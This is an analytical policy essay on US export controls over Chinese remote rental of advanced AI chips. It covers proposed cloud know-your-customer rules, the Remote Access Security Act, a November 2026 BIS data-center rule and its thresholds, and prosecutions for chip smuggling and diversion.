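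King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that China rents between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. For the maximum, King started with the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold from 2022 through 2025, then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and capacity used by leading US AI developers, which left the capacity that anyone could rent. The minimum comes from press reports of rentals to Chinese companies, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

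The maximum is a limit on supply and is weak evidence of Chinese demand. The two lower figures are fairly close, but they aren't independent, because both depend on the same kind of reporting. Press reports can also mix planned clusters with running ones. About a million is a reasonable guess for the first half of 2026, though it could easily be wrong by half.

Developers in China seem able to use these chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data between China and a foreign data center. Training requires fast connections among the chips in a cluster, but the engineers directing the work can be far away. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models this way. One reader of the ChinaTalk article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle than the delay.

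### The proposal to identify cloud customers

The US government first tried to find out who was renting chips remotely. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities, mainly to stop hackers from using American servers. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 also called for reports on large training runs.

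In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have required US providers of cloud infrastructure, and foreign resellers of their services, to collect and verify each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details. A provider would also have had to tell Commerce if it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks. Commerce could have restricted or banned accounts that posed a threat. It based the proposal on emergency economic powers rather than export control law, so it did not have to show that renting a chip was an export.

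Commerce never put the proposal into effect. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, the main basis for the training reports, but left his own 2021 order in place. ChinaTalk was still calling for customer identification in April 2026, and *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says the idea has strong support in both parties.

The rule would have given officials a good deal of information about Chinese customers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But it would not have covered Aolani, Indosat or Datasection when they rented out their own servers, because none of them is a US provider.

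### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that BIS may regulate, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House passed a first version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins.

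The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection, from somewhere other than where the item is. The bill covers such use only if the Commerce Secretary determines that it "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Negligent access counts, but the bill doesn't change the standard for criminal liability. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations but wouldn't need their approval.

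The bill would not itself require anyone to get a license. BIS would have to decide which items, customers and uses to cover, and could go well beyond AI chips. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the AI policy think tank IAPS mentions chip design software and AI models as other possibilities.

Senators Dave McCormick (R) and Ron Wyden (D) introduced a narrower version in December 2025. It covers only items on the Commerce Control List that a "foreign person of concern" uses through a cloud infrastructure service. In the House debate (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), Representative Michael Baumgartner described the House bill as if it had a similar limit, naming users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. But the text the House passed refers to any "foreign person", so it could cover a German company if the Secretary found a serious risk.

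The House bill was still in the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. It is not among the three chip bills in the House text of this year's defense bill.

### Whether BIS already had the power

Supporters of the bill mostly said that BIS lacked the authority to control remote chip rental. McCormick said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for it. *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024), by the law firm Akin, gives the same reading of existing law. The statute supports this view because, as the law firm Freshfields points out, it lists exports, reexports and in-country transfers but not remote access.

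The Commerce Department seems to have changed its position in June 2026, when it issued an "is informed" letter in which, according to Mayer Brown, it appears to assume that it already has power over remote access. The firm objects that this assumption contradicts the three advisory opinions, and that Congress would not be considering the bill if BIS already had that power.

The advisory opinions are better evidence for Mayer Brown's view than the bill, because they show how BIS itself read the law for years. Courts are usually reluctant to infer much from a bill that hasn't passed, and Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that an agency may already have. BIS can change its reading, but it should expect a court to ask for a good explanation if an industry has relied on the old one.

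The two sides are also partly arguing about different powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long put conditions on hardware that restrict who may use it remotely, as it did under License Exception APP and again in January 2026, when it required buyers of H200s in China to screen out unauthorized remote users. Its authority to do this is fairly strong because it can refuse permission to export the chip, but it has much weaker authority over a service that involves no export. If an American company buys chips from an American seller, installs them in Texas and rents them to a customer in Beijing, the chips are not exported or reexported. Nor is there an in-country transfer, because that can only take place abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would make the most difference in cases like this.

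### The dispute over open rental

Supporters of open rental argue that it keeps the chips under the control of an operator outside China, who knows who is paying and how many chips they are using, and can cut them off if the United States or the host country asks. A chip that BIS licenses for sale to a company in Shanghai is much harder to get back. Chinese developers that depend on foreign data centers also give the United States leverage it would not have over owners of Huawei chips.

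Rental also brings money to American companies, but in the documented cases they earn it by selling the hardware, while the rent goes to operators in Japan, Malaysia and Indonesia. Nvidia defended its sales to foreign cloud companies by saying that winning their business was "critical to maintain American technology leadership", according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. If chips are scarce, however, Nvidia could probably sell them to someone else.

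Opponents answer that a rented chip trains a model as well as one the developer owns. "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," Representative Bill Huizenga said in the House debate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. Cloud access also let Chinese companies use Blackwell chips that BIS was refusing to license for sale to them, which made the refusals less effective.

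The argument about oversight is sound only if someone monitors the tenants. No general rule required operators to tell US officials about Chinese tenants, and in Datasection's case an intermediary stands between the operator and the user. Cutting off a tenant can stop its next training run, but the tenant keeps any model it has already downloaded.

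## The November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies

Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center will supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Most of the customers covered are Chinese. BIS added the requirement as section 744.24 of the EAR, in the same interim final rule that restricted sales to Malaysia and four other countries.

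The parent-company requirement never applied to Datasection, because it is a Japanese company. But if Datasection rents thousands of chips to Tencent, as the *Financial Times* reported, a seller that knows this now needs a license to send Datasection more chips.

### What triggers the license requirement

The control covers processors in 3A090, computers in 4A090, their ".z" equivalents, and the related software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster. It leaves out chips below the 3A090 thresholds, such as the H20, and separate high-bandwidth memory, which a data center can't use on its own.

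The rule depends on what the seller knows at the time of the transaction. A seller that ships a server in January and learns in March that a Chinese company has started renting it did not violate section 744.24 by shipping it. But knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says that chip exporters, foundries and data centers must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. A seller would be taking a serious risk if it accepted an order for 5,000 B200s from a small hosting firm without asking who would use them.

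BIS wants these checks to cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau. That is broader than the test for a license, which depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A seller may find that a businesswoman in Shanghai owns 40 percent of a Singaporean tenant and still not need a license, but her stake would be a good reason to check more closely where the tenant's managers work.

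The control applies to "direct or indirect" access, and to computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. "Indirect" covers access through intermediaries, so if a data center rents chips to a reseller in Tokyo, and the reseller rents them to Tencent, the data center is still supplying Tencent. "For" probably covers contractors, such as a Singaporean AI company that rents chips in its own name to train a model that a Beijing company has ordered.

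The rule applies no matter which foreign country the data center is in, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the new limits as applying to data centers in countries under US arms embargoes. Exporters already needed a license to send advanced chips to those countries, so the new control matters in places like Norway and Japan, where they normally didn't need one. Unlike the five-country requirement, it has no exclusion for American owners, so Oracle's data center in Johor is subject to it too.

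### The threshold of 12 million TPP

The requirement applies only when a data center supplies Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. A site with 50,000 H100s is below the threshold if it rents 700 of them to a startup in Beijing and the rest to Europeans. To convert the threshold into chips, divide it by the TPP of one chip:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Racks |
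|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 76 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 24 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 575 | 18 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 334 | 5 |
| Nvidia Rubin (preliminary) | about 140,000 | about 86 | 2 |

(The first three rows assume four eight-chip servers in a rack, and the last two assume 72 chips in a rack, as in the racks that Indosat bought for its data center in Jakarta.)

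The 758 H100s would draw a little under one megawatt, about a tenth of the size at which BIS told chip sellers in 2025 to scrutinize a data center more closely. The known rentals are far above the limit. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Jakarta total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit, and the cluster that ByteDance and Aolani planned in Malaysia would be more than a hundred times the limit.

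BIS set the threshold as a fixed amount of computing power, so as chips get faster, it will take less and less hardware to exceed it. Two racks of Rubin chips are a small order, so sellers will have to ask about tenants in many sales that now look routine.

TPP also measures speed rather than total computing. A company that rents 700 H100s for three years is below the threshold, even though it can do several hundred times as much computing as a company that rents 800 for a weekend, which is above it.

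The sources differ on whether an operator must add up the TPP it supplies to all its Chinese customers. Suppose a data center rents 200 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese companies. Each tenant has about 3.2 million TPP, and together they have 15.8 million. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the threshold as power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". BIS uses both the singular and the plural in the preamble. The word "aggregate" suggests adding the customers' TPP together, and a careful operator would do so until BIS clarifies the rule.

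Once a data center is over the threshold, the license requirement applies to chips that will go into it for any customer, not only those that Chinese companies will use. As worded, the rule would require an operator with 1,000 H100s rented to a Chinese developer to get a license to add a single server for a German hospital. This is one reason Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's.

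### A new order, a new tenant and two linked sites

If the Norwegian-owned hosting firm in Oslo orders 63 eight-chip B200 servers from California and tells the seller that they are for a cloud company in Shenzhen, the seller needs a license, because the 504 chips have a combined TPP of about 18 million. The seller would still need one if the order were split. A first delivery of 40 servers would come to only 11.5 million, but the seller already knows that the data center will exceed the threshold when the rest arrive. If the firm wants only 40 servers and has no other Chinese customers, the seller doesn't need a license.

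In the second case, nothing is shipped. A data center in Madrid has run 2,000 H100s for Spanish banks since 2024, and in January 2027 it agrees to rent 800 of them, or 12.7 million TPP, to a company in Hangzhou. BIS treats the change as a transfer (in-country), so somebody needs a license before the tenant starts work. According to the preamble, that could be the data center's owner, its operator or another party making the transfer. The rule applies even if the Spanish company bought its servers secondhand and never dealt with an American seller. Renting out only 700 chips requires no license, but renting the same tenant another 100 later does.

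In the final case, a Swedish operator rents a Chinese developer 500 H100s in Stockholm (7.9 million TPP) and 400 in Helsinki (6.3 million). Each site is below the threshold, but their total of about 14.2 million is above it. The sites count together only if they are "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites connected, digitally or otherwise, so that they pool their resources, spread work among themselves, copy each other's data and operate as one. If the operator's software moves the developer's jobs to whichever site has free chips and keeps copies of its data at both, the sites are linked and the operator needs a license. If the sites share only an owner and a billing system, they probably aren't linked.

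Many cloud companies fall between these two descriptions. They let customers copy data between regions, but each customer decides where its jobs run. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding sites together as key subjects for industry comments. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

### A license for the chips and not for the service

Section 744.24 requires a license to send a chip to the data center or to change what the data center uses it for. BIS did not declare that renting out a chip is an export, and the service stays outside the EAR, but BIS can refuse a license for the hardware the service needs.

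Older end-use controls work the same way. A seller needs a license to ship a processor that it knows is for a missile in certain countries, even though launching a missile is not an export. Congress told the Commerce Department in 2018 to keep lists of end uses that threaten national security, and running a data center for Chinese AI developers is arguably such a use. Wiley Rein concludes that BIS has materially narrowed its old position on cloud computing but has not entirely overturned it.

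BIS's legal position is strongest for new shipments, because an item leaves the United States or crosses another border. The Madrid case is harder because the chips stay in the same racks and the same company still owns them, runs them and rents out their computing time. An operator could argue that its end use is "operating a cloud service" and that one new customer doesn't change that. BIS can answer that a transfer under the EAR includes a change in end use, and that it has now defined serving Chinese companies above 12 million TPP as a separate end use.

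That answer is coherent, but it comes close to licensing the service itself. If the only thing that changes is who logs in, the rule has much the same effect as the Remote Access Security Act would have had, even though Congress has not passed that act. A court might find this troubling, but an operator would have difficulty getting one to consider the question because Congress exempted export controls from most judicial review.

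### US parts inside foreign products

BIS also closed a loophole in the de minimis rule. Suppose a Japanese company builds a $10 million research system around $2 million of American AI servers and sells it to a data center in South Korea. The system's US content is 20 percent, below the usual 25 percent limit, so the sale would normally be outside the EAR. Under section 744.24, the company can't rely on that percentage if anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision because the US-origin items remain subject to control inside the finished product.

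### How BIS will review applications

BIS will decide applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy for most other ways of getting the same chips to the same companies. For a company based in Shenzhen that wants B200s, the rules are now as follows:

| What the company does | What the supplier needs |
|---|---|
| Buys them for its data center in Shenzhen | A license, with a presumption of denial |
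| Buys them for its subsidiary in Osaka | A license, with a presumption of denial |
| Rents 334 or more from a Norwegian operator | A license, reviewed case by case |
| Rents up to 333 from a Norwegian operator with no other Chinese customers | No license under section 744.24 |
| Rents any number that are already in Texas | No license |

The new rule therefore still treats renting chips more leniently than buying them, though it requires approval for large rentals abroad. BIS can defend the difference by arguing that an operator can cut off a tenant's access. Case-by-case review would let BIS approve these rentals on conditions, such as requiring the operator to report how the tenant uses the chips.

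It also gives the administration considerable discretion during trade talks with Beijing. BIS could approve most applications or almost none without changing the regulation, so the effect on Chinese developers will depend heavily on decisions it doesn't normally publish.

### The exception for commercial recommender systems

The license requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", which rank videos, products or posts by predicting what each user will watch, buy or click on. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives online retailers and social media companies as examples of businesses that use them, and says their systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

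The exception is valuable to some of the largest Chinese tenants. ByteDance needs a great deal of computing power to recommend videos to TikTok's users, and Alibaba needs it to recommend products. Without the exception, a European data center that helped TikTok recommend videos could have needed a US license.

But ByteDance and Alibaba also develop large language models, and they can use the same chips for that work. If ByteDance rents 2,000 H100s for recommendations and later trains a language model on them, the data center's end use changes and a license is required. The operator may not notice, because it can see how heavily the chips are used, but its contract may not allow it to look at the tenant's programs or data.

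Usage patterns offer some clues. A system that recommends videos to live users handles a stream of short, separate requests and is busiest when people are awake. Training a large language model keeps many chips working together at a steady rate for weeks. But companies also have to train their recommender models, and some recent ones use the same basic design as language models, so the two kinds of training can look very similar from outside.

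An operator that doesn't want to rely only on its tenant's assurances could insist on the right to inspect a sample of programs and logs, or keep recommendation work on a separate cluster that the tenant's language-model team can't use. Either measure would help the operator notice a change of use, but wouldn't work well against a tenant determined to deceive it, since an inspector who sees only selected programs can miss others.

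It is also unclear how to count mixed use. If ByteDance rents 1,000 H100s and uses 600 for recommendations, the other 400 total only 6.3 million TPP. The operator needs no license if BIS subtracts exempt use before applying the threshold, but may need one if the exception covers only data centers that Chinese tenants use only for exempt purposes.

The security judgment behind the exception is debatable. In 2024 Congress passed a law to force ByteDance to give up TikTok's US business, partly because lawmakers feared that China's government could use the recommendation algorithm to influence what Americans see. BIS's preamble to the November rule lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of advanced AI. BIS could respond that ByteDance already has its algorithm, and that denying it rented chips would do little to reduce this danger while hurting a lot of ordinary commerce.

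### The February 2027 deadline for existing providers

Some operators were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a license within 90 days of 19 November 2026 (by 17 February 2027) or "face future export restrictions".

The timetable is tight because operators must obtain the license by the deadline, not just apply for it. The government can take up to 90 days to decide, so an operator that applied on the first day could get its decision on the last, even if nothing went wrong. Comments on the rule close only four weeks before the deadline, which leaves BIS little time to fix any problems that companies identify.

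Normally, a company that needs a license and doesn't get one violates the EAR and faces penalties. BIS instead warns these operators about their future supply of chips, probably because an operator that keeps serving the same tenant with the same servers is not exporting, reexporting or, on most readings, transferring anything, so BIS may have no transaction to license. BIS can still refuse to let the operator buy more hardware.

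That should persuade a growing cloud company, which will want Nvidia's next generation of chips, but it may not persuade an operator that has finished building and has a five-year contract with a Chinese tenant. For such cases, BIS also mentions Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign companies involved in evading the rule. A designation could hurt even an operator that has all the chips it needs, because the operator might be unable to get spare parts.

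An operator whose Chinese tenants run only recommender systems does not seem to need a license by February, because BIS states the exception immediately after the deadline in its preamble. But Morrison Foerster highlights the relationship between the deadline and the exception as an issue, so an operator with ByteDance as a tenant would be wise to get a written answer from BIS.

### The dispute over earlier deployments

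The 90-day provision covers what operators do next, but it doesn't settle whether their earlier conduct was allowed. The Bureau of Industry and Security makes several assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster considers these assertions open to challenge.

The disagreement is probably about the word "for". BIS describes the older parent-company requirement as covering chips exported "for entities headquartered in" D:5 countries or Macau, and calls the new control a "logical extension" of it. If a Malaysian operator bought 500 servers because ByteDance had agreed to rent all of them, BIS could say that the servers were for ByteDance and that such exports had required a license since November 2023.

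The operators have good arguments that the old rule did not cover these rentals. BIS's example in the old section 744.23 was a cloud provider headquartered in China, not a foreign provider with a Chinese customer. BIS had told companies since 2009 that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and Wiley Rein says that before this rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access to places where exporting the chips would require a license. BIS would also have had little need to extend the old rule if it had already covered these rentals.

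In its May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allowed bona fide operators to keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. This is of limited help to the operators, because BIS was discussing chips that the guidance itself had called into question, mainly those in Chinese-owned data centers, and it did not suggest that the original sales were lawful.

The operators seem to have the better argument for ordinary rentals, in which the operator pays for the chips and could rent them to someone else. BIS has a much better case where a Chinese company chose the servers, financed them and has exclusive use of them for most of their working life. The foreign company may then own them only on paper, and the 2009 opinion, which concerned a shared service, gives it little protection.

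The maximum civil penalty for violating the EAR can be twice the value of the transaction, which for a $2.5 billion cluster would be $5 billion. If the original sale was a violation, General Prohibition Ten could also stop the operator from running the servers. An operator that applies for a license by February has to tell BIS who its Chinese tenants are and how much they use, which may give BIS evidence for a case about the original purchase. Before they file, its lawyers will want to know whether a license covers only future use.

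### Who wrote the rule and why it came in November

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules, but it described this one as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The attribution may reflect a disagreement within the administration over how hard to press China, but none of the agencies has explained it. The rule could disturb the trade truce with Beijing, for which Treasury is partly responsible because Secretary Scott Bessent has been involved in the talks.

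BIS released the text on 16 November, the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping, according to Macau Daily Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The week before, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026), Dille calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

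The scandal probably explains the rule's date better than its content. The rule is 132 pages long and amends ten parts of the EAR, which would have been hard to do in a week. Wiley Rein calls it long-awaited, and BIS had already sent a letter in June in which it seemed to assume that it had some power over remote access. Morrison Foerster says the administration was also under pressure because Congress was expected to question it closely about chips reaching China.

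BIS issued the rule without asking for comments first, as the Export Control Reform Act allows, so companies had three days to read it before it took effect. Some of its changes were widely expected, but Morrison Foerster says others were not and will have major implications for many industries. The firm advises companies to consider raising their concerns with BIS directly or through trade associations.

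Two Singapore ministries responded cautiously, saying that they were consulting companies about the effect on business and that they "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). This statement does not commit Singapore to enforcing the US rule. Singapore would have to decide separately whether its own law forbids a company there from renting chips to a Chinese customer.

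Tanner writes in *YTL denies report that its data centre gave China access* that the Malaysian company YTL Power International denied a media report that its data center unit had helped give Chinese customers access to Nvidia chips. Before November 2026, such access could be legal, and a company might have denied it mainly to avoid bad publicity. Since then, such a report could also give a chip seller reason to suspect that its next delivery to that company needs a license.

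### What Chinese companies can still rent

The largest gap is in the United States. When an American company buys chips and installs them in Texas, nothing is exported, so no one needs a license under this section for a Chinese developer to rent 80,000 H100s there. A Norwegian operator would need a license to rent the same developer 800 H100s.

BIS could partly defend this because US officials can investigate an operator in Texas much more easily than one in Johor. But no general rule requires the American operator to tell the government about its Chinese tenants, and a model trained in Texas is just as useful to a Chinese developer as one trained in Norway. The rule may even push some rentals from Southeast Asia to the United States, where BIS would need legislation like the Remote Access Security Act to control those rentals.

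Rentals below the threshold are also unrestricted. DeepSeek reported that training V3, which was among the best open models at the end of 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The same work would take about five months on 757 H100s, just under the threshold, so a Chinese company could train a similar model on a single rental that needs no license.

Much larger models would take too long to train. At 8 bits, 12 million TPP is 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second. A developer that achieved 40 percent of that speed, a good result, would need more than five years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The threshold is therefore an obstacle to the largest training runs, though developers can do more with the same computing power as training methods improve.

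A company could also split its work among several providers. BIS adds linked data centers together, but doesn't seem to add up everything one customer rents. Ten unconnected operators could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese developer, for a total of 7,000 chips and 111 million TPP. The developer would have trouble training one large model on them, because connections between data centers are slow. Researchers have found ways to train with much less communication, but most developers still prefer a single cluster.

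Splitting works better for answering users' questions, generating training data and running small experiments, which divide easily into separate jobs and make up a large part of what AI companies do with their chips. The ten sites might count as linked if the developer connects them with its own software, but each operator would probably know only about its own contract and so would have no reason to apply for a license.

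The knowledge requirement also limits what BIS can do about concealed ownership. A Chinese company that rents through a front company in Dubai has indirect access, so the control covers it in principle, but the data center has to discover the arrangement. It will probably notice a new company with no employees that orders 2,000 B200s, but it may not notice when an established firm with real customers quietly passes half its capacity to a Chinese partner. A Chinese developer can also move its headquarters to Singapore, and if the move is genuine and no parent remains in China, the control no longer applies to it.

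It is less clear how the rule applies to companies that sell access to finished models. Suppose an American AI company runs its model on 5,000 H100s in Ireland and sells access to businesses through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model. If Chinese companies account for a fifth of the traffic, they use the equivalent of roughly 1,000 H100s. BIS says it wants to stop Chinese companies from using large amounts of computing power for "training or running" advanced models, and on a broad reading, the Irish data center supplies that power "for" them.

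On a narrower reading, the customers are buying answers rather than access to computing power, because they can't choose what the chips run. This seems closer to what BIS had in mind, since the preamble discusses data centers and remote access to semiconductors throughout. But it would leave a loophole, because a Chinese developer can train its own model on another model's answers. BIS should say which reading it intends, because an AI company can't easily tell from the words "direct or indirect access" whether it counts as a data center operator.

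Operators can also stay outside the rule by using slower chips. A Malaysian operator could rent a Chinese company 20,000 H20s, with a combined TPP of 47 million, and section 744.24 would not require a license for them because the H20 is not in 3A090. The H20 is still well suited to running finished models. An operator whose data center uses Huawei's chips doesn't apply to BIS for a license either, although BIS's warning about General Prohibition Ten may still worry the data center's owners.

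The control partly covers chips that arrived before November 2026. If their owner takes on a Chinese tenant and goes over the threshold, it needs a license, as in the Madrid case. An owner that was already over the threshold has until February. An owner might argue that its servers were never subject to the EAR, for example because a factory in Taiwan shipped them straight to Germany in 2024, when the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips did not apply to shipments to German companies. BIS can reply that the rule now applies worldwide and that the change of use is a new transaction. Either way, BIS would first have to learn that a data center in Germany had a new tenant, and neither the original seller nor the German government has a general duty to tell it.

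## Resale, transfer and smuggling after the first sale

Chinese companies have also obtained chips through diversion, in which someone moves a chip to a user or place that the license or rules did not permit. Until 19 November 2026, an exporter could ship H200 servers to an independent company in Malaysia without a license. A buyer in China who couldn't get a license therefore needed only a middleman in Malaysia to order the servers and pass them on.

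### Which rule each step breaks

Suppose a trading company in Kuala Lumpur had promised 100 H200 servers to a customer in Shenzhen. In March 2025, it ordered the servers from a California seller and signed a statement that it would run them in its own data center.

The false statement was a violation in itself. Section 764.2 of the EAR forbids anyone to mislead BIS, directly or through another person, in connection with an export, so a lie to the seller can violate it. The shipment was also an unlicensed export to China, because a stop in Malaysia doesn't change the destination. BIS can impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export without proving knowledge, so even the deceived seller faced some risk of a penalty. A criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted willfully, which would protect an honest seller but not the trading company.

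If the trading company bought the servers honestly and only found the Shenzhen customer six months later, the original export was lawful, and the violation is the unlicensed reexport from Malaysia to China. If the company instead sells the servers to a Chinese company's subsidiary across town, they never leave Malaysia, but the sale is still an unlicensed in-country transfer because of the parent-company requirement. In all these cases, anyone who later buys, finances or repairs the servers knowing their history violates General Prohibition Ten.

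### The Texas and Supermicro cases

In the clearest case, Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, which at $25,000 to $30,000 each would be 5,300 to 6,400 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. The chips went to China, Hong Kong and other destinations.

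More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme. KEDT (2025) reports that the US attorney in Houston called Hao Global a shell company with almost no assets and described the case as the first arrest and conviction for AI diversion. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison at a sentencing set for February 2026, and the company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain.

In December 2025, the Department of Justice announced charges, not yet proven, against two other men in the same investigation, the head of a Virginia IT company and the owner of a New York technology company. According to the complaint, conspirators bought chips through intermediaries who claimed to be buying for customers in the US or in countries to which chips could be exported without a license. Workers in US warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fake company, and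 the export papers allegedly listed the chips as generic computer parts. A false US customer helps a smuggler because a sale within the United States is not an export, so the seller makes no export filing and has less reason to ask about the customer's parent company.

A larger case concerns servers made by Super Micro, a California company. On 19 March 2026, a federal court in New York unsealed an indictment of Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, the company's general manager in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Fortune (2026) reports that the three allegedly sent servers with H200 and B200 chips to Chinese buyers through a company in Southeast Asia. Police arrested Liaw and Sun, while Chang remained a fugitive. Prosecutors have not accused Super Micro itself of wrongdoing.

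The indictment values the diversions between late April and mid-May 2025 at about $510 million, according to Converge Digest. The $2.5 billion figure usually given in news reports is the total the Southeast Asian company allegedly spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. The defendants allegedly used fabricated records, staged inspections and thousands of "dummy" servers to mislead Super Micro's compliance staff and US officials. If the allegations are true, an inspector who counted the servers at the data center could have missed the diversion.

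The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) notes that prosecutors still have to prove their case.

Within two weeks, the Justice Department indicted two Americans and a Hong Kong national for allegedly conspiring to send Nvidia servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia said this showed that its checks work, because the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us", according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. This is some evidence that Nvidia's screening of its own customers works, but the Super Micro servers allegedly passed through a manufacturer that Nvidia supplied.

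### Prosecutions in Singapore and Taiwan

Asian governments have brought cases under their own laws. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Singapore's law minister said the servers, which might contain Nvidia chips, had gone to Malaysia, and that he didn't know whether Malaysia was their final destination. The transactions under investigation were worth about $390 million.

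The fraud charge let Singapore act without enforcing American export rules. Its prosecutors must prove that the men deceived the suppliers, but not that any chip reached China, so a conviction would be weaker evidence of diversion than Hsu's guilty plea. Taiwan has charged nine people, including Nvidia and Super Micro employees, over illegal exports of AI servers to China, according to PBS.

### What investigators know about Megaspeed

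Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia. According to press reports, it split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, in 2023.

Before November 2026, a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could usually buy such chips and rent them out legally, so the size of Megaspeed's purchases doesn't show that it did anything illegal. To prove an export violation, investigators would probably have to show that Megaspeed sent chips to China or handed them to a Chinese-owned company, that its headquarters or ultimate parent was really in China, or that it lied to its suppliers.

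In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement does not give the results of the inspection and refers only to criminal conduct "that may have occurred".

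Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips after Nvidia's ban. Malaysian trade records show that it imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia says the ban is still in place and that Commerce has since let it send Megaspeed only parts and replacements. Both accounts could be true if Megaspeed got the chips from a server maker or reseller, but in that case the ban had little practical effect.

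Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had given US officials a count of Megaspeed's chips that was 50,000 too low. Nvidia's explanations are hard to reconcile. In mid-November 2025, it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in the right place and that the US government had said it didn't need to cut Megaspeed off. Nvidia now says it had already cut Megaspeed off five months earlier. In December 2025, it said it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware, without giving a number. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed equipment.

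These discrepancies are good evidence that Nvidia didn't know where all the chips were, but weaker evidence that the chips went to China, because servers can sit in boxes for months before anyone installs them.

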